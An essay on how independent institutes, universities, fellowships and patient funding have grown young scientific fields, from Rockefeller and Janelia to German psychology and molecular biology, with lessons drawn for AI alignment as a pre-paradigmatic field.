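# How well research institutes outside academia grow young scientific fields, and what this means for AI alignment

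## What a pre-paradigmatic field is and how its growth can be judged

A pre-paradigmatic field is an area of research whose members do not yet agree on its basic problems, its methods or what would count as progress. The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" for the shared problems, methods and model solutions that students of a settled science learn. AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, is often called pre-paradigmatic. Much of its early work came from donor-funded institutes, company laboratories, workshops and paid fellowships outside universities. Other young sciences have relied on similar organisations, with mixed results. Their history is evidence about whether such organisations produce lasting findings and researchers who stay in the field.

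### Science before a paradigm

Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, described mature science as puzzle-solving, in which researchers take the foundations of their subject for granted and work on detailed problems. The second chapter, *The Route to Normal Science*, describes the period before a field reaches that stage. Before Newton, one school of optics held that light was particles given off by objects. Another held that it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and a third that it was an interaction between that medium and something leaving the eye. No writer could assume a common body of belief, so each rebuilt the subject from its foundations, chose the observations that suited him, and argued with rival schools as much as he studied light. Kuhn thought these writers were scientists but that their combined work fell short of science.

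Research on electricity was in much the same state in the early eighteenth century, with nearly as many theories as leading experimenters. Those who thought of electricity as a fluid paid special attention to conduction, and several of them tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did more than any other argument to win the next generation over to his theory, even though the theory could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. His school prevailed by solving a problem that the others had to take seriously, rather than by negotiating a compromise with them.

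In Kuhn's account, a field usually gains specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum along with its first paradigm. He allowed exceptions to this pattern, which otherwise seems to leave little room before a paradigm exists for field-building, the deliberate work of enlarging a field through jobs, training, meetings and money. The pattern does not hold for medicine, technology and law, which serve social needs outside the field. Biochemistry skipped the period of competing schools because it grew out of specialties that were already mature. Kuhn also remarked that the outward signs of specialisation had recently become prestigious in themselves, which makes a new journal or society weak evidence that a field has matured.

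Kuhn was uneasy about the before-and-after picture. In his preface he called it "much too schematic", and in a 1969 postscript he wrote that even the rival schools of the early period have paradigms of a sort. At maturity, a field acquires the kind of paradigm that picks out challenging puzzles and gives capable people a fair chance of solving them. Whether a field has such a paradigm is a more useful test of its maturity than whether everyone in it agrees.

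The standard objection to applying these ideas to modern fields is that "pre-paradigmatic" suggests a paradigm is on its way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes how new disciplines seeking recognition and funding took up the idea, because it let a group of quarrelling schools present itself as a science in its infancy. Kuhn did not encourage them, and argued that some social sciences might never sustain long periods of puzzle-solving. The label has also led to a forecast that proved too pessimistic. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) called artificial intelligence a field without a paradigm, and gave this as the reason it could not make systematic progress beyond short spurts. AI advanced very quickly over the next fifteen years, still without an agreed definition of intelligence. Perhaps deep learning supplied the missing paradigm, or perhaps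 the field never needed one.

### The dispute over alignment

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, describes the field's aim as building AI systems that behave in line with human intentions and values, and its boundaries as vague and disputed. Some alignment researchers train models on human judgements, some study the internal workings of neural networks, and others do mathematics about idealised agents. In *Pre-paradigmatic*, Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations (the theory of what agents and goals are), says that people often apply Kuhn's term "pre-paradigmatic" to both agent foundations and alignment as a whole, because there is no generally accepted set of concepts and methods. Dovetail adds that people do broadly agree on which problems need a paradigm.

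The literature on AI alignment shows this lack of unity. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports a data-driven survey by Kirchner and colleagues that found five clusters of alignment writing: work on agents, work on tools such as language models and classifiers, theoretical foundations, human values, and governance. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) calls the field "deeply divided" between behavioural approaches, which roughly work on what a model does, and representational ones, which work on what goes on inside it. The field's boundary is also unclear. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that if AI safety covers all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, it includes work on algorithmic bias, yet many safety researchers do not treat it that way in practice.

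Lee Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) is the most developed objection for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute. Sharkey argues that this specialty took nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of brain-like networks. For example, researchers who look for the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron are repeating what Hubel and Wiesel did with living neurons in 1959. On this view, the specialty has always had a paradigm, though not a very productive one, and the latest version of that paradigm was in crisis by 2025. Sharkey concedes that interpretability could fairly count as pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as a branch of machine learning instead.

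Parts of alignment now have puzzles in Kuhn's sense as well. In 2026 Anthropic set AI agents to work on ten defined alignment failures, including deception, and scored each method by how much of the gap to perfect performance it closed. The best method against deception beat ideas from experienced researchers. Work on such problems is far from the state of optics before Newton, although a score that one company uses is not yet a standard that the field accepts. The label "pre-paradigmatic" fits the theory of agents better than it fits this kind of work. Alignment also resembles Kuhn's exceptions. It serves a need outside itself, as medicine does, and borrows heavily from established sciences, as biochemistry does, so its institutions may not have to wait for a paradigm.

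### Where a young field might grow

An independent institute is a research organisation run neither by a university nor by a company that sells products. It is usually funded by grants or donations, as the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico has been since it began studying complex systems in the 1980s. An industrial lab is a research group inside a company, funded by the company's business. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, have labs that work on alignment. A workshop brings people together for a few days or weeks to work on a common subject. A fellowship programme gives a newcomer a paid placement under a mentor, lasting from weeks to a few years.

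People hold four different views about where a young field does best. Some favour small independent institutes, which can back a strange question before any discipline recognises it. Others think a field lasts only when universities take it in, because they train successors and offer permanent posts. A third group favours industrial labs because they can provide the same people with money, equipment and hard practical problems for years. A fourth thinks the organisation matters less than the network of people who meet, teach one another and carry ideas from place to place.

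### Yardsticks for growth

Comparing these views requires a measure of success. Use of a field's results by people outside the founding group is a better measure than the number of people or papers. Outsiders have no stake in the founders' reputation, so when a result helps them with their own problems, that is evidence of its value that praise from colleagues cannot provide. Patterns of co-authorship give a rough indication of the same thing. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, traced eight fields from their beginnings and found that each started as small, disconnected groups of collaborators and changed structure as it developed.

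Retaining researchers is another sign of growth, since a field that attracts many newcomers but loses most of them has to keep teaching the basics. So is having institutions that survive their founders. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) treats institutional stability as something a movement must achieve in addition to emerging and gaining prestige. Survival alone is weak evidence, though, because an institute with an endowment can keep operating after it has stopped being useful.

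The hardest measure to apply is whether a field has standards that catch errors. Without them, a field could do well on the other measures and still be wrong. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) observes that mainstream AI has public benchmarks, reproducibility checklists and a habit of releasing code, which help others find mistakes. Success in alignment means that certain disasters never happen, so a good test score offers less reassurance. The paper therefore calls for full transparency of methods, systematic attempts to break results, and very conservative conclusions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) notes that using benchmarks as stand-ins for what people value has been criticized as "safetywashing".

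### The arithmetic of field reproduction

A field's growth depends on both recruitment and retention. Suppose each active researcher stays for T years and each year brings in r recruits who go on to do research in the field themselves. Each researcher then brings in r × T successors in total. The field sustains itself if r × T is at least 1 and otherwise shrinks, unless people keep arriving by some other route.

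In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, each brings in one lasting recruit every ten years (r = 0.1) and stays for eight years (T = 8). Then r × T is 0.8, and in an average year 10 people join and 12.5 leave. If researchers stayed for ten years, r × T would reach 1 and the field would stop shrinking. If a donor instead pays for five extra recruits a year from other fields, the field grows until it reaches 200 people, when 25 arrivals a year match 25 departures. If the donor then leaves, the field starts to shrink by 2.5 per cent a year, which no one could have predicted from the head count alone.

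In *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008) built a fuller version from a model of epidemics. It divides people into four groups: those who might take up an idea, those who have encountered it and are still learning, those who publish on it and can pass it on, and those who have stopped. Active researchers expose new people at a yearly rate of β × I × S/N, where I is the number of active researchers and S/N is the share of the population still open to the idea. They stay active for 1/γ years on average. Early on, when S/N is close to 1, each of them passes the idea to β/γ others, which epidemiologists call the reproductive number, R₀. It has the same form as r × T, with β in place of r and 1/γ in place of T. As fewer people remain open to the idea, each researcher recruits fewer of them and growth levels off.

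The team counted authors in six fields by searching large publication databases by keyword and citation, then adjusted the model until its curves matched the counts. These are their rounded estimates.

| Field | New adopters per active researcher per year (β) | Years active (1/γ) | R₀ | Output exponent (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 13.4 | 4.8 | 64 | 1.28 |
| Cosmic strings | 4.5 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.13 |
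| Prions and scrapie | 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.78 |
| H5N1 influenza | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.87 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.0 | 10 | 9.7 | 1.32 |
| Quantum computing | 3.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.37 |

Every field's value is well above 1. Apprenticeships, the time between encountering an idea and publishing on it, lasted from 1.4 to 5 years. The last column gives α, from a separate finding that the number of new papers in a year is proportional to the number of new authors raised to the power α. Twice as many new authors goes with about 2.6 times as many new papers when α is 1.37, but only about 1.7 times as many when α is 0.78.

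The model's close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model has nine adjustable parameters and most of the curves it had to match rose smoothly. Bettencourt and colleagues acknowledge that they would need more data to tell whether a field grew by recruiting new people or by converting those already nearby. They also note that the result for inflation depends more on growth in the pool of potential recruits than on the contact rate, so it does not mean that each cosmologist recruited 64 others. The model counts an author who published once as an adopter, whereas r in the simple arithmetic covers only people who stay.

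A field's ability to recruit new authors cannot be the only yardstick for judging it, as cosmic strings show. These are hypothetical defects left over from the early universe, and for years they competed with inflation as an explanation of the universe's large-scale structure. By 2008 precise measurements favoured inflation, but the study of cosmic strings was still adding hundreds of authors a year.

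### Why the evidence is hard to read

All six of those fields had already taken off when the team chose them. Nobody fitted the model to fields that failed, so it cannot show what distinguishes them from fields that grew. Most writing on research institutes has the same survivorship problem, because historians are drawn to famous institutes and failed ones leave few records. Frickel and Gross drew on negative cases as well as positive ones, which too few studies do. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) also describes epidemic models as best suited to a field's expansion, a stage that a pre-paradigmatic field may not have reached.

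Good programmes also choose good people, so their alumni's success may partly reflect whom they admit rather than what they do for them. This is called a selection effect, and it makes the influence of fellowships and institutes on Kuhn's career hard to judge. He credited three years as a Junior Fellow at Harvard with making his move from physics to history possible, and the idea of a paradigm came to him during a year at a residential research centre, where he was struck by how much social scientists disagreed about fundamentals. But Harvard had picked him out as exceptional beforehand. Separating a programme's effect from selection requires the counterfactual, which is what the same person would have done without the programme. Kuhn thought the move "might not have been achieved", and he was better placed to judge than most, but he could not observe what would have happened otherwise. Studies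 of alignment fellowships face the same difficulty, and comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place is about the best available remedy.

Young fields are even harder to judge because they can take decades to grow. Quantum computing grew very slowly for more than twenty years before speeding up, and to fit this pattern, Bettencourt and colleagues had to start the supply of new recruits in their model in 1990. An evaluator in 1985 might reasonably have cut the field's funding. Ideas also cross disciplines slowly. *Can epidemic models describe the diffusion of topics across disciplines?* (2009), a self-described proof of concept, followed research on kinesin, a protein that moves cargo inside cells, and estimated incubation periods of roughly 4 to 15.5 years, which is longer than most grants last.

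## The case for small independent institutes

Many grants end before a slow-growing field produces results. Supporters of small independent institutes think that universities make this problem worse and that a new subject does best in an organisation with its own money, few people and no departments. Most of the systematic evidence for this view comes from biomedical research, where historians and economists have compared large numbers of organisations and scientists.

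### Why a university might be the wrong place to start

A university department has to teach the whole of its subject, so it often recruits to fill a gap in its coverage. Hollingsworth (2002), in *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science*, argues that departments which control their own hiring tend to choose specialists with narrow interests. Someone whose research question falls between departments is a poor candidate for all of them. An institute has no curriculum to cover, so it can ignore most of a subject and hire whoever is best placed to work on a chosen problem, even someone who cannot teach.

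Funding committees can favour established work too. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), a study of how the terms of funding affect what biologists choose to work on, opens with the case of Mario Capecchi. In 1980 Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. Four years later he had strong results, and the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The work earned him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007. Capecchi was able to do it at a university on an ordinary grant, but only because he was willing to risk losing his funding.

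New fields also seem to need people from several disciplines who talk to each other often. A chemist may know a method that would solve a bacteriologist's problem without either realizing it, and much of what each knows is not written down. Hollingsworth thinks a moderate range of disciplines works best. If everyone has the same training, nobody questions the shared assumptions, and if the range is too wide, people cannot follow one another. At Oxford and Cambridge colleges, an archaeologist might dine beside a physicist, but it was bad manners to talk about one's own research at high table. At the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research in New York, everyone worked in or near biomedicine, and the lunch tables seated eight so that each table could hold a single conversation, usually about science.

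A small autonomous organisation can act quickly on what comes out of those conversations. Its director can hire someone without the usual credentials and start a laboratory in a new area without persuading a department to give up a post. A small organisation is also easier for one person to oversee. Hollingsworth (2004), in *Institutionalizing Excellence in Biomedical Research*, argues that a rare leader can run a small institute well while steering it into unfamiliar areas, but that this gets much harder as the organisation grows and acquires more divisions and rules.

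Finally, funders have to be patient. Suppose a scientist can use a familiar method that produces one good result a year, or try a new one that produces nothing for three years and then has a 60 per cent chance of producing three a year. Over ten years the familiar method yields ten results, while the new one yields an average of 12.6 (0.6 × 3 × 7). But if a funder reviews the work after three years, the familiar method will have produced three results and the new one none. Gustavo Manso, one of Azoulay's co-authors, built a formal model of this choice. In his model, the contract that best encourages exploration tolerates early failure and rewards later success. Without the later reward, people could coast. Prompt feedback also helps, because researchers learn sooner which ideas to abandon.

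The case for small independent institutes is that they can more easily offer all of these conditions at once, though a university could in principle offer any one of them.

### Hollingsworth's count of major discoveries

J. Rogers Hollingsworth, a historian and sociologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, spent more than a decade studying why some research organisations produced many more biomedical breakthroughs than others. He defined a major discovery as a finding or process that led to a new way of thinking about an important problem and that scientists in many fields found useful. His definition is close to the yardstick of use by outsiders, although he measured it through prizes.

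A discovery counted if it won a Nobel Prize in physiology or medicine, a Nobel Prize in chemistry for work relevant to biomedicine, or one of several other major awards, such as Britain's Copley Medal and the American Lasker Prize. Hollingsworth also included work that had received ten Nobel nominations in three different years before 1940, and work that the Nobel committees had shortlisted as worthy of a prize up to that year. He and his colleagues then credited each discovery to the organisation where it was made, or to both organisations if a scientist had done part of the work in one and part in another.

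The team carried out case studies in about 200 research organisations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. For comparison, they included some with excellent reputations but few or no major discoveries. Only six organisations had many major discoveries: the Pasteur Institute in Paris, the University of Cambridge, the California Institute of Technology, Harvard's College of Arts and Sciences, the Johns Hopkins medical school and Rockefeller. Despite its small size, Rockefeller had the most, with more than all the institutes of Germany's Kaiser Wilhelm Society and its successor, the Max Planck Society, combined. Hollingsworth lists 27 scientists who did all or part of their prize-level work at Rockefeller.

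He credits the most successful organisations with moderate scientific diversity, frequent contact across fields, and leaders who could see where science was heading and offer tough criticism in a supportive way. These organisations could also make their own appointments and move into new areas quickly. The less successful ones tended to have sharp divisions between departments, centralised control of budgets and research programmes, or so many disciplines that people could not communicate. These faults were more common in very large organisations.

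### How Rockefeller worked

The institute's founders set out to separate research from teaching. In 1897 Frederick Gates, a Baptist minister who advised John D. Rockefeller on his philanthropy, complained that American medical research was done by doctors in time taken from their private practices. Most of the scientists Rockefeller's circle consulted wanted to attach the new institute to a university. Gates and the Rockefellers refused because they wanted researchers to have proper salaries and no other duties.

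Independence made recruitment difficult at first. Senior professors would not leave secure posts for a new institute, and people warned young scientists to stay away. Simon Flexner, who directed the institute from its founding in 1901 until 1935, hired a mixed group that included many immigrants, several of them Jewish at a time of strong antisemitism. Hollingsworth thinks their lack of ties to American universities and disciplines turned out to be an advantage.

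The founders expected no quick results and doubted that the institute would make any important discoveries. Flexner told one young scientist who was changing fields that he expected nothing from him for at least two years. Even so, laboratory heads sent detailed reports to a board of eminent scientists that met several times a year, and for a long time the institute kept only about one in twenty of its junior researchers. Flexner often gave those who left another year's pay, which helped them find university posts. By 1935 more than 150 scientists who had trained there were professors at leading American universities, so the institute was supplying researchers to the wider field as well as to its own laboratories.

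Oswald Avery's work on DNA is Hollingsworth's main example of what daily contact could achieve. Avery was a physician who studied pneumonia and had no formal training in chemistry or genetics. In the 1930s he ate lunch with some of the world's best protein chemists and asked them for help in their laboratories. In 1944 he and two younger colleagues published evidence that genes consist of DNA, contradicting the dominant view at Rockefeller that genes were proteins. Hollingsworth doubts that Avery could have learned enough to do this anywhere else, though nobody can check that.

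Cell biology is a better example of a new field. Albert Claude came to the institute in 1929 and tried to isolate the agent that caused a cancer in chickens. He spun broken cells in a high-speed centrifuge, found tiny particles in them, and used the electron microscope, then a new instrument, to study their structure. Claude left in 1949, and the head of his laboratory retired a year later. Rockefeller's custom was to close a laboratory when its head left, which is part of what Hollingsworth means by flexibility. The same flexibility that let the institute enter new areas could have ended this one, but Herbert Gasser, the second director, broke the custom. He bought an electron microscope and became the nominal head of the group so that two junior researchers, Keith Porter and George Palade, could continue the work. The institute also published a journal for the subject, now the *Journal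 of Cell Biology*, and in 1974 Claude and Palade shared a Nobel Prize with Christian de Duve, another Rockefeller scientist.

### A proposal for two dozen institutes

Hollingsworth later proposed repeating the experiment on a larger scale. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of his plan, the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the other main US funder of basic research, would fund more than two dozen small institutes next to universities but independent of them. The institutes would have little bureaucracy and no conventional departments. His models were Rockefeller, the Salk Institute in California and the Santa Fe Institute, which therefore had an interest in publicising the idea.

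Putting the institutes beside universities would give them access to students, libraries and colleagues without subjecting them to departmental hiring. The Arc Institute, founded in California in 2021, comes close to this design. It gives its core investigators renewable eight-year funding and partners with Stanford and two campuses of the University of California. These partnerships also make Arc's own contribution harder to measure. For example, people at Arc, the universities and the chipmaker Nvidia jointly developed Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA from across the tree of life.

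### What the Rockefeller record can support

Hollingsworth chose Rockefeller for close study because it ranked first, then looked for the reasons. His comparison group makes this sounder than most histories of famous institutes, but he and his colleagues already knew which organisations had succeeded when they described them. Hindsight makes leadership particularly hard to judge. Flexner's support for risky work looks far-sighted because much of that work succeeded, but he also encouraged Michael Heidelberger to leave, and Heidelberger went on to found quantitative immunochemistry. Without a scale fixed in advance, it is also easy to call the diversity at any successful institute "moderate". A stronger test would rate organisations on these features first and count their discoveries later.

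Rockefeller was also very rich. Until the mid-1950s it took no money from outside the Rockefeller family, and in 1939 it could spend 23 per cent more than its income because it had built up a surplus. Hollingsworth replies that other institutes founded at about the same time, including the Phipps Institute in Philadelphia and the Carnegie Institution in Washington, also had wealthy backers, and that none of them matched its record. This is a good answer to the claim that money explains everything, but it also weakens the case for independence, because the Carnegie Institution was separate from universities too. So were the Kaiser Wilhelm and Max Planck institutes that Rockefeller outperformed.

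A wider sample suggests that results vary a great deal. Pendelbury's *Cold Spring Harbor Tops Among Independent Labs* reported citations to papers published between 1973 and 1987 by 74 independent American institutes, mostly biomedical. A few had at least as much impact as the leading universities. A donor deciding whether to found an institute needs to know how the typical one performs, which a list of the best does not show.

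Another difficulty is that four of the six top performers were universities or parts of universities. Rockefeller became a graduate university in 1953, after a committee had considered closing it or merging it with an existing university. Bertil Hille, one of the 27 scientists on Hollingsworth's list, began his prize-winning work there as a student. Hollingsworth says Rockefeller remained more like an institute than an ordinary university, with no departments and only 128 students by 1966. Even so, the common feature of the best organisations was probably close contact between fields, which some universities also achieved.

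Rockefeller's lead over universities did not last, either. When Rockefeller opened, American medical schools were poor places to do research, but by the late 1980s many other centres were strong. By then the best young scientists could run their own laboratories at universities, while those at Rockefeller usually had to wait until they became full professors. An institute may have the most to offer while universities are neglecting its subject, and less once they catch up.

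For young fields, the most serious limitation of Hollingsworth's evidence is that he counted major breakthroughs within existing paradigms, which he distinguishes from Kuhn's rare changes of paradigm. Most of the scientists on his list could rely on established methods in chemistry, bacteriology or physiology. Cell biology was new, but it grew out of mature specialties, as biochemistry had. The record is good evidence that a small, mixed institute can extend established sciences into new areas, but much weaker evidence about a field whose members still disagree about what would count as a result.

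### Patient money inside universities

Despite its name, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American non-profit organisation, spends most heavily on scientists who work elsewhere, chiefly at universities. In the period that Azoulay and colleagues studied, universities and other research institutions nominated candidates, and the winners stayed at their own institutions. The study therefore tests the effect of generous, patient funding on its own, but not whether leaving a university helps.

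Hughes investigators typically received five years of support, usually renewed at least once, and could change direction whenever they liked. For renewal they submitted only their five best papers from the period and a short plan. Those who lost their appointment received two more years of funding. A standard NIH grant, by contrast, lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project, and was harder to renew after a failure. The Hughes institute's reputation for leniency at the first review had some basis, since 15.5 per cent of investigators lost their appointment then, compared with 28.3 per cent at the second. A scientist's recent publications predicted the outcome of the second review but not of the first.

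Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but depended on ordinary grants. The two groups were not equally accomplished, so the team estimated each person's probability p of a Hughes appointment from earlier publications, NIH funding, career stage and other characteristics. They removed people with no reasonable match, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They then weighted each prize winner by p/(1 − p), so a prize winner with an even chance of appointment counted nine times as much as one with a one-in-ten chance. Finally, they compared how much each group's output had changed since before the appointments.

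By this method, a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 per cent, the number in the top 5 per cent for citations by 55 per cent, and the number in the top 1 per cent by 97 per cent. The two groups performed similarly for about three years and began to diverge only after four or five. Hughes investigators also moved further from their earlier topics. The keywords on their old and new papers overlapped about 10 per cent less than those of the prize winners.

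Hughes investigators also published 35 per cent more failures, meaning papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of greater risk-taking, because simply choosing better scientists should not produce more failures. But total output rose by a similar proportion, so the share of papers that failed may hardly have changed, which makes the increase weaker evidence of risk-taking than it first appears.

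The larger worry is a selection effect. According to the blog Nintil, the Hughes investigators already had 2.28 times as many top-1-per-cent papers on average as the prize winners before their appointments. Over their whole careers the ratio was 2.65. The most successful investigator had 144 such papers, against 38 for the most successful prize winner, even though the comparison group was five times as large. The Hughes panel could also weigh each candidate's ideas in depth, which gave it information that publication and grant data don't contain. Comparing the changes in each group without the weighting gives a gain in top papers of 43 per cent instead of 97. Azoulay and colleagues prefer the higher figure because the two groups were on different paths before the appointments and the weighting corrects for this. But it can correct only for differences that appear in their data, so both figures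 could be too high.

Prestige and money also make the result harder to interpret. Azoulay and other colleagues later found that papers published just before a Hughes appointment went on to receive 12 per cent more citations than expected, as The Scientist reported. The appointment could not have improved work already in print, so some of the citations reflect status, but this effect is too small to explain the main result. Hughes investigators also had much larger budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than scientists on NIH grants.

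The NIH's own version of this approach, the Pioneer Award, gives scientists up to five years of flexible funding. An evaluation of the award, which Nintil also reviews, found a similar pattern. Outside experts rated the work of 35 early winners above that of unsuccessful finalists and of similar scientists with standard grants. But the same money spent on randomly chosen ordinary grants would have produced about twice as many papers and usually more citations in total. An earlier report found that 80 per cent of unsuccessful applicants pursued their idea at least in part, and 24 per cent pursued it completely. For a funder who cares mainly about rare, outstanding results, long-term flexible funding may still be a good investment, but some of the work would have gone ahead without it.

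### Janelia and the newer institutes

In 2006 the Hughes institute opened its own research campus, Janelia, in Virginia. Its planners took Bell Labs and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, as precedents. They allowed 15 or 20 years for results, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment* (2007). The planners chose two subjects they thought others were neglecting: how neural circuits process information, and new imaging methods. Laboratory heads run small groups, do experiments themselves and have neither tenure nor government grants.

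Twelve years after Janelia opened, two of the Hughes institute's own scientists, Rubin and O'Shea, reported in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* that more than 900 laboratories had received its fluorescent dyes and 1,500 had received its fruit-fly strains for controlling where genes are active. Its three main papers on sensors that make active neurons glow had received more than 3,600 citations from other scientists. These figures are more informative than the total of about 4,100 publications on COKI's *Janelia Research Campus* page, because they show that outsiders found the tools useful in their own work. A Janelia team has since helped produce a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, which the campus presents in *Male CNS Connectome*.

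It is unclear whether the Janelia Research Campus was the best use of the Hughes institute's money. Janelia costs about $130 million a year to run, and when the institute decided to build it in 2001, the alternative was to fund 60 more investigators at universities and other institutions. Rubin and O'Shea are confident that Janelia did things nobody else would have done in the same period, but concede that its impact is hard to compare with that of academic laboratories.

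They also found that independence did not keep the campus unconventional. Without pressure from management, people drifted towards protecting successful programmes and building individual reputations. Janelia therefore limited each research area to 15 years. By then, other institutions should be willing to support a successful area, and Janelia should give up on a failed one. This rule makes a field's long-term survival depend on other organisations, and the deadline could still cut off a subject that grows as slowly as quantum computing did.

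Focused research organisations, which Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed in 2020, are a newer and more temporary design. Wu (2023) describes them as a response to projects that need too much teamwork for a university laboratory but would produce public goods that no company could sell at a profit. Usually, a team with a chief executive receives about five years of funding to build a particular tool or dataset, then closes or turns into something else.

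By late 2025 Marblestone's organisation, Convergent Research, had launched ten focused research organisations. In *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, a Federation of American Scientists interview with the two founders, Marblestone credits these organisations with a 27-fold improvement in the cost-performance of studying proteins and with software that helped start an industry in AI for mathematics. But he runs the programme, and his claims about its output have no comparison group. Rodriques himself calls the model "still an experiment". In December 2025 the University of Glasgow announced a project with Convergent's British arm to gather evidence on how such organisations might work in Britain (*Focused Research Organisations*, 2025). The NSF had already announced a programme of up to $1 billion for independent research teams.

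Even if these organisations do well, they may suit a field only once it has settled some of its basic questions. Marblestone advises founders to say exactly what they will build and why it would be far better than what exists, and warns them against merely proposing to investigate a question. Researchers who cannot yet agree on what to build would find it hard to write such a proposal. They would need something closer to the open-ended institutes that Rodriques treats as a separate type, where the funder pays people to work out what the problem is.

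## The case that a field lasts only when universities take it in

Janelia's 15-year limit on each research area depends on other organisations, usually universities, taking over the successful ones. People who favour universities accept that an institute may be a good place to start a field, but they think the field will fade unless universities adopt it, because universities supply most of the replacements for researchers who leave, retire or die.

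### How universities keep a field going

A degree course brings new students into a subject every year, and fees or state funding help pay their teachers. Some students go on to a doctorate, which gives them several years of supervised research and a qualification that employers elsewhere recognise. A few then get permanent posts and can spend decades on the same subject. When they retire, their departments still need someone to teach their courses. Academics also edit and referee most scientific journals, usually without extra pay. A field with few degree programmes of its own, such as complexity science, has to recruit people trained by other departments.

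A field's survival depends as much on research posts as on doctoral degrees. Suppose a professor works for 25 years and graduates one doctoral student every two years. If one in ten of those students finds a lasting research post in the field, she leaves 1.25 successors on average, and the field can sustain itself. If only one in 15 does, she leaves 0.83 and the field shrinks, even though she has trained just as many people.

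### Why psychology became a discipline in Germany first

In the classic study of this argument, *Social factors in the origins of a new science* (1966), the sociologists Ben-David and Collins asked why experimental psychology became a discipline in Germany when people in Britain and France were interested in similar ideas. They argued that the ideas needed for a new science are often available for a long time and in several places, but grow into a discipline only where people can make an academic career out of them.

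To test this, Ben-David and Collins took the psychologists named in histories of the subject, worked out who had taught whom, and drew the results as family trees for Germany, Britain, France and the United States. They counted people as founders if they had not studied under a psychologist but had trained pupils who became psychologists. They counted people with important ideas but no such pupils only as forerunners. German founders had long lines of descendants, and many American lines led back to German teachers. The British and French lines were short.

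Ben-David and Collins explained the difference through the career of Wilhelm Wundt, who began as a physiologist. German universities had created many chairs of physiology in the mid-nineteenth century and filled them with fairly young men, so the next generation faced a long wait. Philosophy offered better prospects but had less scientific prestige. Wundt took a chair of philosophy and brought the experimental methods of physiology with him, a kind of move that Ben-David and Collins called "role hybridization". In 1879 he founded a psychological laboratory at Leipzig, the first to operate continuously. In Britain and France, researchers with similar interests usually had private means or some other profession, and could not offer their pupils a career in psychology. American universities were expanding and could offer one, so Wundt's American students went home and opened laboratories like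 his.

The main criticism is that the explanation depends too heavily on Wundt. Ash (1980), in *Academic Politics in the History of Science*, thinks it "most doubtful" that role hybridization applies to anyone else, and cites Kurt Danziger's work on other reasons Wundt changed fields. The family trees record who taught whom but not why anyone chose psychology, so they do not resolve the question. They also start from people whom later historians thought worth including.

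Ash also questions how well German universities supported the new science. Wundt supervised 186 theses in philosophy and psychology and, by his own count, had employed 17 assistants by 1909. Five ended up teaching at Leipzig, four went abroad, and only three obtained permanent positions at other German-speaking universities. The rest apparently left psychology. Another group, the 13 scholars who wrote their second major thesis (the qualification for university teaching) under Wundt, did somewhat better, and six of them found positions elsewhere in Germany. Carl Stumpf's institute in Berlin produced only 11 psychologists in 27 years.

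Psychologists in Germany also held chairs that belonged to another discipline, in their case philosophy. In 1913 more than a hundred philosophers signed a petition against giving any more of these chairs to experimental psychologists, and German universities had no national diploma in psychology until 1941. Ben-David and Collins were probably right that where an idea becomes established depends on jobs. But the United States had the most jobs for psychologists, and its universities were willing to create new departments. Germany's early lead did not give psychology a secure place in German universities.

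### Warren Weaver and molecular biology

If posts and students matter this much, a donor who wants to start a field might do better to fund people already at universities than to build an institute. The Rockefeller Foundation, which was separate from the Rockefeller Institute but funded by the same family, took this approach to biology in the 1930s. In 1932 it put Warren Weaver, a mathematician from the University of Wisconsin, in charge of its natural sciences programme. Weaver thought the methods of physics and chemistry could transform the study of living things, and he concentrated his budget on scientists willing to try them.

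Weaver called the subject "molecular biology" in the foundation's report for 1938. The Rockefeller Foundation credits him with coining the term and lists the field among those it helped to start. The historian Lily Kay writes in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) that the foundation spent about $25 million on the programme in the United States between 1932 and 1959. It also supported laboratories in Europe, including William Astbury's at Leeds, where he used X-rays to study the structure of wool and other fibres. The physicist Max Delbrück went to the California Institute of Technology on a Rockefeller fellowship, and there he began the work on viruses that led to the phage group.

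Weaver's money sometimes changed what people studied. Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, had been working out the structures of minerals. Weaver told him the foundation was more interested in biological molecules, and Pauling turned to haemoglobin and then to other proteins. He already had a post, a laboratory and students, so the foundation had to fund only the new research.

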